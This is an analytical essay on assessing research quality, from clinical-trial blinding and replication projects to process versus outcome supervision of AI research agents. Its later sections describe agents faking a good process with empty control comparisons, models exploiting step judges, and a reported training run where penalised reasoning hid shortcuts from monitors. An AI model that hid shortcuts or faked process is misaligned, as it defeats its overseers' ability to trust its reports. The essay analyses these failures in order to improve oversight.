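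On the other hand, few trials use both kinds of assessor. Most of the 21 tested surgery or other procedures, and most had very subjective outcomes, so the 36% may not apply elsewhere. In *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024) surveyed 41 studies of both designs and concluded with high certainty that unblinded assessors inflate subjective outcomes, with a ratio of 0.69. Their ratio for unblinded patients who report their own outcomes is 0.36, the same figure one gets by converting the result of an earlier review of just 12 trials. That review found the bias mainly in alternative medicine, so the 0.36 probably rests largely on the alternative medicine trials.

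Validating an AI judge by how often it agrees with people can miss bias, because a few errors matter a great deal if they all favour the same side. In the 21 trials, blinded and unblinded assessors typically agreed on 78% of patients, and reclassifying about 3% of the patients in a typical trial would have removed the bias.

### Adding up quality points

If several features each matter a little, it seems natural to give a point for each and add them up. By the late 1990s, medical researchers had dozens of scales that did this. In 1999 Peter Jüni and colleagues applied 25 of them to the same 17 trials, which compared two forms of the drug heparin for preventing blood clots after surgery. They used each scale to divide the trials into high and low quality, and asked whether the newer form was better:

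| What the scale implied | Number of scales |
|---|---|
| Only the low-quality trials show that the newer drug is better | 6 |
| Only the high-quality trials show that it is better | 7 |
| Quality makes little difference | 12 |

A reviewer could therefore have reached either conclusion by choosing a scale. The total scores were not significantly associated with the size of the effect.

In *Scoring the quality of clinical trials*, Assendelft, Koes and colleagues (2000) objected that they had changed their scale since 1991, when the version Jüni's team used was published. This is a fair complaint about how the comparison portrayed their work, but reviewers still could not tell which of the 25 scales to believe. Chance probably also explains some of the disagreement among the scales, because the comparison divided only 17 trials into two groups.

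Jüni and colleagues had more success when they tested features separately. Trials with unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 35%, while concealment and the handling of dropouts made no significant difference. The blinding result was only just significant (p = 0.046), and with three features tested, one such result could easily be luck. It is more believable because the trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors later showed bias in the same direction.

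Total scores mislead because they weight every feature equally or arbitrarily. Suppose an auditor gives research agents a point each for ten good habits, such as keeping a tidy log and running a control comparison, but only the control comparison affects whether conclusions are right. A run with the nine other habits would score 9 and a run with the control and five others would score 6, although the second run's conclusion deserves more trust. The auditor would do better to record the ten features separately and test what each one predicts.

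### Registered reports

Psychologists have tried to change how studies are done as well as how readers grade them. For a registered report, before anyone knows the results, a journal reviews the study's question and methods and agrees to publish it. This goes further than preregistration because it commits the journal as well as the researcher.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. The 96% figure is hard to believe. If half of tested hypotheses are true, and studies detect 80% of the true ones and wrongly support 5% of the false ones, only 42.5% of results should be positive.

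The gap doesn't show how much more reliable registered reports are. Researchers may have picked riskier hypotheses for them, and many were repeating earlier studies that they had reason to doubt. The reliability of the standard papers also depends on why 96% of them reported positive results. If journals refused to publish negative results, every published result would be positive, but in this example 94% of them would still be true, the same share as among positive results in registered reports. If researchers had instead adjusted their analyses until half of the false hypotheses appeared to succeed, only about 62% of the positive results would be true. Scheel and colleagues' comparison can't separate these explanations.

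In *Initial Evidence of Research Quality of Registered Reports Compared with the Standard Publishing Model*, Soderberg and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to rate 29 registered reports and 57 comparable papers on 19 criteria. The registered reports had higher average ratings on all 19. On a scale from −4 to +4, the advantage was about one point for the rigour of the methods and close to zero for novelty. But authors chose the format themselves, so careful researchers may have been more likely to use it. Raters could often recognise a registered report, and many psychologists already thought well of the format. Ratings of rigour are opinions about process, and nobody repeated the studies to see whether the better-rated ones held up.

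### A retracted paper about rigour

A more direct approach is to use rigorous methods and then repeat the studies. *High replicability of newly-discovered social-behavioral findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) reports on four laboratories that did this with 16 new findings, using large samples, preregistered tests and detailed sharing of materials. It reports that 86% of replication attempts succeeded, far more than in most earlier projects, and attributes the high rate to these practices.

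Even taken at face value, the study couldn't support that explanation, because it had no comparison group that left the practices out. The 16 findings might have replicated well because the laboratories had chosen robust effects in their pilot studies. The laboratories also used all the practices together, and the news release *Social-behavioral findings can be highly replicable* (2023) acknowledged that this "kitchen sink" approach didn't isolate the effect of any one.

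In September 2024 *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper. The journal had investigated for more than seven months after a critique by Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, as Jessica (2024) recounts in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*. The retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), faults the paper for misstating the hypotheses the project was designed to test. The paper also said its analyses were preregistered, but those behind the claim in its title were not. The authors had selected some outcome measures and analyses "with knowledge of the data".

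The retraction shows that a study of good practice needs the same checks as any other study, not that large samples or preregistration are useless. Several of the authors were leading advocates of preregistration, and a reader who trusted the paper because it mentioned preregistration would have been wrong. The critics found the problem by comparing the paper with the project's earlier plans.

### What the largest replication project found

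The SCORE programme, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, aimed to find quicker ways to tell which findings are credible. It involved 865 researchers and sampled claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., April 2026) reports replication attempts for 164 of those papers. About 49% succeeded by the usual standard, a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

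Tyner and colleagues point out that a replicated result can still be misinterpreted, because the original study and the replication may share a flaw. The replication success rate also ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 definitions of success, so anyone who wants to know which features predict replication needs to choose a definition first, preferably before looking at the data.

Abatayo and colleagues, in *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, looked for indicators that correlate with repeatable findings. The typical correlation between an indicator and a measure of repeatability was 0.08, though the strongest reached 0.55. If half of all papers replicate and half have some feature, a correlation of 0.08 means that 54% of the papers with the feature replicate, compared with 46% of the rest. That difference is too small to help much in judging a single paper.

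The results of different kinds of check didn't agree much either. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that other researchers could at least roughly reproduce the original numbers for 91% of papers that shared both data and code, compared with 38% of those whose data they had to reconstruct from public sources. Shared code makes a calculation easier to repeat, but the claim it supports may still be false.

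Human forecasters predicted replication outcomes better than any simple indicator. Two groups reached 76% and 78% accuracy, although these figures use the best-performing measure for each group. None of three automated systems was consistently effective. Human readers may combine many features in ways that a checklist misses, or they may mainly notice which claims are implausible. The second skill would be less useful in automated alignment research, where the weak-teacher study found that people are poor at predicting which ideas will work.

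### Judging the method after seeing the result

Any study that relates process to results must hide the results from the people grading the process. In *Publication Prejudices* (1977), the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported different results. Reviewers were much harsher on manuscripts whose results contradicted their theoretical views, and they criticised the methods as well as the conclusions.

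Emerson and colleagues (2010) ran a larger experiment, *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review*, with more than 200 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals. They wrote two versions of an invented paper, one in which a treatment worked and one in which it made no difference, and planted the same errors in both:

| | Treatment worked | No difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers recommending publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
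| Average score for the methods, out of 10 | 8.24 | 7.53 |
| Average number of planted errors found | 0.41 | 0.85 |

The methods sections were word for word the same. A journal might reasonably prefer a positive finding because it may be more useful to doctors, but that can't justify a higher score for identical methods. The reviewers also seem to have looked harder for mistakes when the result disappointed them.

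People make the same error when they judge decisions. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described a doctor who recommends a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Students rated the doctor's thinking as better when the patient survived than when he died, even though the doctor had the same information in both cases. When asked, most of the students agreed that the outcome shouldn't count.

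The outcome should sometimes count, because if a judge doesn't know what the doctor knew, a death is some evidence that the doctor missed something. In the experiment, though, the students had all the relevant information. An auditor with a research agent's full trajectory is in nearly the same position, and can assess without knowing the right answer whether a control comparison was adequate.

Outcome bias could create a false link between process scores and correctness. Suppose 100 runs are equally careful and half of them reach the right answer. If auditors who can see the answer key add 0.7 points to the process score of every correct run, roughly the difference Emerson and colleagues found, the scores will appear to predict correctness. Hróbjartsson and colleagues guarded against this by hiding the comparisons between assessors from the colleagues who scored the trials' features. Auditors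 of agents could likewise score runs without seeing the answer key, the benchmark score or any later replication.

### An experiment for research agents

Developers can run better experiments than meta-epidemiologists. A developer can give an agent the same question again with one feature of the investigation changed, but nobody can repeat a clinical trial on the same patients that way. A developer can also plant the answer in advance and check whether the agent finds it. Meta-epidemiologists don't know how well a treatment really works, so they can only say that one group of trials reports more benefit than another.

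As an illustration, a developer could collect 200 questions with known answers, such as which hidden behaviour a model has, and run the same agent on each question twice. In one run, the instructions require a control comparison before the agent commits to a conclusion. In the other, they require the agent to spend the same effort rereading its notes. The rereading plays the part of the dummy pill, because otherwise any benefit might come from working longer. The results might be:

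| | Right after rereading | Wrong after rereading |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with the control instruction** | 90 | 35 |
| **Wrong with the control instruction** | 15 | 60 |

The agent is right 62.5% of the time with the control instruction and 52.5% without it. Only the 50 questions that it gets right in one run and wrong in the other help show which instruction is better. It got 35 of these right with the control instruction and 15 without it. If the instructions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

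The agent won't always follow the instruction, so auditors need to check the trajectories. Suppose it runs a control in 70% of the runs that require one and in 20% of the others, and the instruction raises accuracy by 10 points overall. The instruction then changed what the agent did in about half of the runs. If it helped in no other way, adding a control improved accuracy by about 20 points in those runs. Comparing only the runs where the agent obeyed with those where it didn't would be a mistake, because the agent may find it easier to design controls for easy questions. That would bring back the confounding that the instruction was meant to remove. Similarly, the agents with simulated organisms may have tested the true fault more thoroughly because they already suspected it.

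A developer could test four features at once by randomly switching each one on or off in every run. Each feature would be on in half of the runs, so every run would provide evidence about all four. The developer could estimate each feature's separate effect, which Protzko and colleagues could not do. The features that looked best would then need another test on new questions.

Some of the new questions should depend on judgement, since that is where bias was worst in medicine. One inexpensive test copies the trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors. The developer gives an agent 500 conversations to label as sycophantic or not, half of them from a model that the agent has trained to be less sycophantic. The agent labels them once with file names that reveal which model produced each conversation and once, in a fresh session, without those names. If the agent finds less sycophancy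 in its own model's conversations when it can see the names than when it can't, the developer has measured the agent's observer bias without an answer key.

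## What happens when agents are rewarded for a good process?

Suppose a developer runs this kind of experiment and finds that control comparisons make an agent's conclusions more accurate. The developer could then use process to evaluate, by looking for control comparisons when deciding which reports to believe. This doesn't change the agent. The developer could also use process to train, by rewarding the agent whenever a run contains a control comparison. Training makes rewarded behaviour more common, so it changes the agent, and it may also change what a reader can infer from a control comparison.

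### Marking the answer or marking the steps

Outcome supervision rewards only the final result, while process supervision grades each step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that was asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out, and goes out three times a day. The model correctly worked out that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and gave the correct answer, 12.

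If a model takes a sound first step and a flawed second step but still reaches the right answer, outcome supervision gives it full marks, while process supervision accepts the first step and rejects the second. If a model instead reasons well but makes a mistake in the last multiplication, outcome supervision gives it no reward, while process supervision still rewards the good steps. Process supervision therefore gives more information about each attempt, but someone has to judge the steps.

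### The case for rewarding steps

The research organisation Ought made an early case for process supervision. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) points out that outcome data is expensive or impossible to get for some of the most important tasks, including alignment research and forecasts decades ahead. People can still have good reasons to trust such work. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan, even though it had never been deployed before. Ought also argued that supervising only the process leaves an AI no outcome measure to game.

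Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind make a related argument about tampering. An agent rewarded for a final score benefits from corrupting whatever produces the score. If a reviewer rewards each action on its own merits, the action's later effects earn nothing extra, so training doesn't encourage the agent to bring them about. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* notes that this idea is now also called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The argument depends on the reviewer judging an action without being influenced by its outcome, which the reviewers at the orthopaedic journals found difficult.

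To compare the two kinds of supervision, Uesato and colleagues trained language models on primary-school maths problems. Some models learned from whether their final answers were right. Others learned to imitate solutions written by people, which counts as process supervision because every step is an example to follow. In some versions, a second model then picked the best of 96 attempts:

| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
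|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers | Judge trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Judge trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The first two models got nearly the same number of answers wrong, but the one trained on outcomes more often reached a right answer through bad reasoning. The size of this difference is uncertain because the people who marked the steps disagreed a lot. The outcome-trained model's rate of 19.8% would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both markers saw it, and 31.7% if one marker was enough.

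Uesato and colleagues also found, surprisingly, that a judge trained only on final answers agreed with the human marks for steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Recognising a bad step was apparently easier for the judge than working out the answer. When they rewarded a model using this kind of judge instead of the final answer, faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

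So outcome data can teach a model to check steps, at least in maths, where bad steps rarely lead to the right answer. Uesato and colleagues expect this to work less well where bad behaviour improves the measured outcome, as when manipulating users makes them report more satisfaction. Alignment research is probably more like that, since several of the shortcuts described earlier raised the agents' scores.

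In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) worked on a larger scale and with harder problems. They collected 800,000 human labels for individual solution steps and trained a judge to predict whether each step was correct. The judge then chose among many solutions to each problem, and its choices were right for 78% of a set of competition problems. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, its choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a judge trained on final answers. The two judges were trained on different data, but the advantage remained in a smaller experiment that used the same data for both.

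In "Let's Verify Step by Step", Lightman and colleagues deliberately didn't train the model that wrote the solutions. They used the step marks only to choose among its finished attempts, which is closer to evaluation, although people often cite the paper as evidence for training on process. The scoring rule would also cause trouble as a reward for research. It multiplies the probabilities that each step is correct to get the probability that they all are. If each step is 98% likely to be correct, a solution with ten steps scores 0.82 and one with 30 steps scores 0.55. An agent rewarded this way could raise its score by running fewer experiments.

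### Why developers went back to outcomes

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* said it was unknown how far these results would extend beyond maths. Ought had expected strong pressure to train on outcomes instead, because a developer who cares about one measure can almost always improve it by training the whole system on that measure. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way had already replaced ones built from separate, understandable parts.

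The reasoning models of 2025 followed this pattern. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model largely by checking final answers with a program that compared maths answers with a key or ran code against tests. Its paper on R1 lists step scoring among its unsuccessful approaches. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct, and expected a model that learned from a step judge to end up exploiting the judge. Checking answers avoided all three problems and needed no human marking.

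Researchers were still working on step rewards in 2026, often with less human marking. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the effect Uesato and colleagues noticed. It rewards a checker only for correctly predicting whether a solution's answer is right, and reports that the checker also gets better at judging steps. *BioPRM* (2026) extends step checking to biological protocols, with a judgement and an error type for each step.

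Research agents pose a harder problem, because opening a file or choosing a dataset isn't right or wrong in the way a line of algebra is. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers have to estimate the value of such actions from how runs end. The reward is then still based on outcomes, but spread over the steps. If agents that recall a published finding usually get the right answer, recalling it will look like a good step, whether or not they test anything afterwards.

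### Showing a feature without doing the work

The main objection to rewarding process is that an agent may learn to display a good process without following one. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on a learned step judge's scores can exploit the judge's quirks without reasoning any better.

Suppose 40 of an agent's 100 runs include a control comparison, and 32 of those reach the right conclusion. Of the other 60 runs, 30 are right. An auditor can reasonably assume that a conclusion has an 80% chance of being right if the run has a control and a 50% chance if it doesn't. The developer then starts rewarding control comparisons, and the agent adds one to 56 of the 60 runs that lacked them. If the added comparisons could only have come out one way, the agent is still right in 62 of 100 runs. But 96 runs now contain a control, and only about 63% of those are right. An auditor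 who still relied on the 80% figure would trust nearly every run too much.

If some of the new comparisons were genuine, rewarding controls could improve the research and still make the number of controls useless as a measure of quality. If the agent ran proper controls in 30 of the 60 runs, and was right in 80% of them, it would be right in 71 runs overall. But if the other 30 runs contained empty controls, an auditor who only counted controls could no longer tell good runs from bad ones.

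In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), language about shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning over the course of training, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

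For every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 went unmentioned. If the number of shortcuts grew by 26%, there would be 126 at the end, and about 46 would go unmentioned, roughly four times as many. Someone monitoring the model by counting mentions would have reported a large improvement while the problem was getting worse.

This was a small run and not part of any production model. But in a comparable Google run with the reasoning hidden, the model discussed shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, which suggests the penalty caused the drop. Even with the penalty, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so its reasoning was still of some use.

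The same could happen with research reports. If a developer takes marks off for every failed experiment an agent mentions, the agent may learn to mention fewer of them. A reader who needs to know how many methods the agent tried would then be worse off than if nobody had graded the reports.

### Protecting a process measure

One reply is to reward some process features and keep others out of training, so that auditors have measures the agent hasn't learned to satisfy. But developers can train on the reserved features by accident, as Google did with its penalty. Anthropic has made this kind of mistake more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. If developers use the affected model's reasoning to start training the next model, that model may partly inherit the misleading habits. Redwood Research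 adds that Anthropic doesn't rely much on reading its models' reasoning in its risk report, so preventing these accidents wasn't a top priority, and the accidents don't represent its safety work as a whole.

Developers can also make a measure less reliable without training on it. If they try ten training methods and keep the one whose agents look most careful, they are selecting for looking careful. A held-out test set loses its value in the same way, and in both cases the damage depends on how often developers consult the measure.

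It also helps to score what the agent did instead of what it wrote. Written reasoning is an incomplete record of what influenced an answer, even before anyone rewards it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* proposes checking steps with a program instead of a learned judge. For a research agent, a program could confirm from the logs that the new method and the baseline ran on the same questions with the same settings. The software that runs the experiments should write these logs, not the agent. But this check wouldn't show whether the comparison was worth making, so an agent could pass it with a comparison whose result was never in doubt.

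The best features to reward are therefore ones that are costly to fake, such as a test whose result could have refuted the agent's claim. As an illustration, suppose an agent believes that a model flatters only Anthropic researchers. Before testing this, it has to give the probability that users from other labs will get ordinary replies. An independent forecaster who knows the background but not the agent's results does the same. The developer grades both with the Brier score, which for two possible results is:

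2 × (1 − probability given to the result that occurred)²

Zero is a perfect score and 2 is the worst. The agent's reward is the forecaster's score minus its own. If the agent says 90% and the forecaster says 30%, the agent gains 0.96 when the users get ordinary replies and loses 1.44 when they don't. An agent that is right 90% of the time in such cases gains 0.72 on average. If it is bluffing and the forecaster's 30% is accurate, it loses 0.72 on average. The agent gains almost nothing from a test whose result everybody expects.

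This would reward agents for risky predictions that come true, which are hard to make without understanding something. Someone still has to check that each prediction is relevant to the claim, or the agent could earn rewards for surprising facts that don't matter. The forecaster also has to be competent, because an agent can easily beat a poor one.

### People who answer for their process

Managers face a similar choice. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, calls it a recurring dilemma in companies and government. Process accountability requires people to justify how they reached a decision, while outcome accountability holds them responsible only for the result.

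Early experiments mostly favoured process. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) had people judge the attitudes of others. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) summarises the results: people who had to justify their process were better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely, but they also used irrelevant information more often. This may be mild box-ticking, since using every piece of information looks thorough whether or not it helps.

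The benefit also depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found in three studies that process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability when each clue contributed separately to the answer, but gave no advantage when the clues interacted.

Hoffmann and colleagues found no benefit in either kind of task. In one experiment, 144 people learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from features such as leg length. Some of them had to explain 20 of their 250 practice judgements well enough for another person to reproduce them. These participants were as accurate as the others, but less confident on the trials they had to explain. The explanations may have added little because everyone was told the correct value after each judgement and earned money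 for accuracy.

A forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, was a much longer test, held in 2014 and 2015. Over ten months, forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. All the forecasters in the main comparison had the same training in good forecasting practice. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be judged on accuracy, on process, or on both equally.

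They built the process score much as a developer might build one for agents. Half of it came from four behaviours that had gone with accuracy in the previous three years, such as updating forecasts often and including links in written explanations. The other half came from other forecasters' ratings of those explanations. The researchers averaged the forecasts in each group and graded them with the Brier score. They also recorded how often people who read an explanation changed their own forecast:

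| What forecasters were judged on | Brier score (lower is better) | Readers who changed their forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The process group, which had the strongest incentive to use the recommended practices, was the most persuasive and the least accurate, and it fell further behind over the ten months. Yet in every group, people who reported using those practices more often were more accurate. Even if a feature accompanies good work when nobody is judged on it, judging people on it may not improve their work.

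Box-ticking is a plausible explanation. The researchers had expected people judged on process to keep to standard practice, which protects them if a forecast turns out badly, and so to learn less by trial and error. But forecasters didn't know exactly which behaviours counted, so they couldn't easily exaggerate them. More useful feedback for the group judged on accuracy could also account for some of the difference. That group received a score whenever a question was settled, while the process group found out what had happened but didn't get detailed accuracy scores until the end. The persuasive explanations also had substance, since readers who changed their forecasts became more accurate 85% of the time, and improved by about the same amount whichever group had written the explanation.

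### From forecasters to agents

Training could give research agents the same habit of sticking to standard practice if the standard steps reliably earn a reward, even though fear of blame probably doesn't motivate them. Agents may also be more likely than the forecasters to exploit a flawed measure. The forecasters got a process score once a month, whereas training can adjust an agent over many thousands of attempts, each time favouring whatever scored well.

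The tournament most resembles alignment tasks whose answers can be scored well, because its questions had clear answers that people could learn from. For such tasks, its results suggest rewarding outcomes, perhaps with some weight on process, since forecasters judged on both were nearly as accurate as those judged on accuracy alone and gave more persuasive explanations. Uesato and colleagues similarly recommend outcome feedback where success can be measured reliably and completely, and process feedback elsewhere.

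The tournament is a poorer guide to questions whose answers can't be checked, such as whether a highly capable model is scheming, and Ought wanted process supervision for those questions. A developer can't reward outcomes there, so the forecasters' better results under outcome accountability are little help. The persuasiveness result is more worrying. The tournament's questions were eventually settled, so the researchers could see that the process group was less accurate. If an agent trained on process became more convincing and less accurate on questions that are never settled, its developer would see only that its reports had become more convincing.
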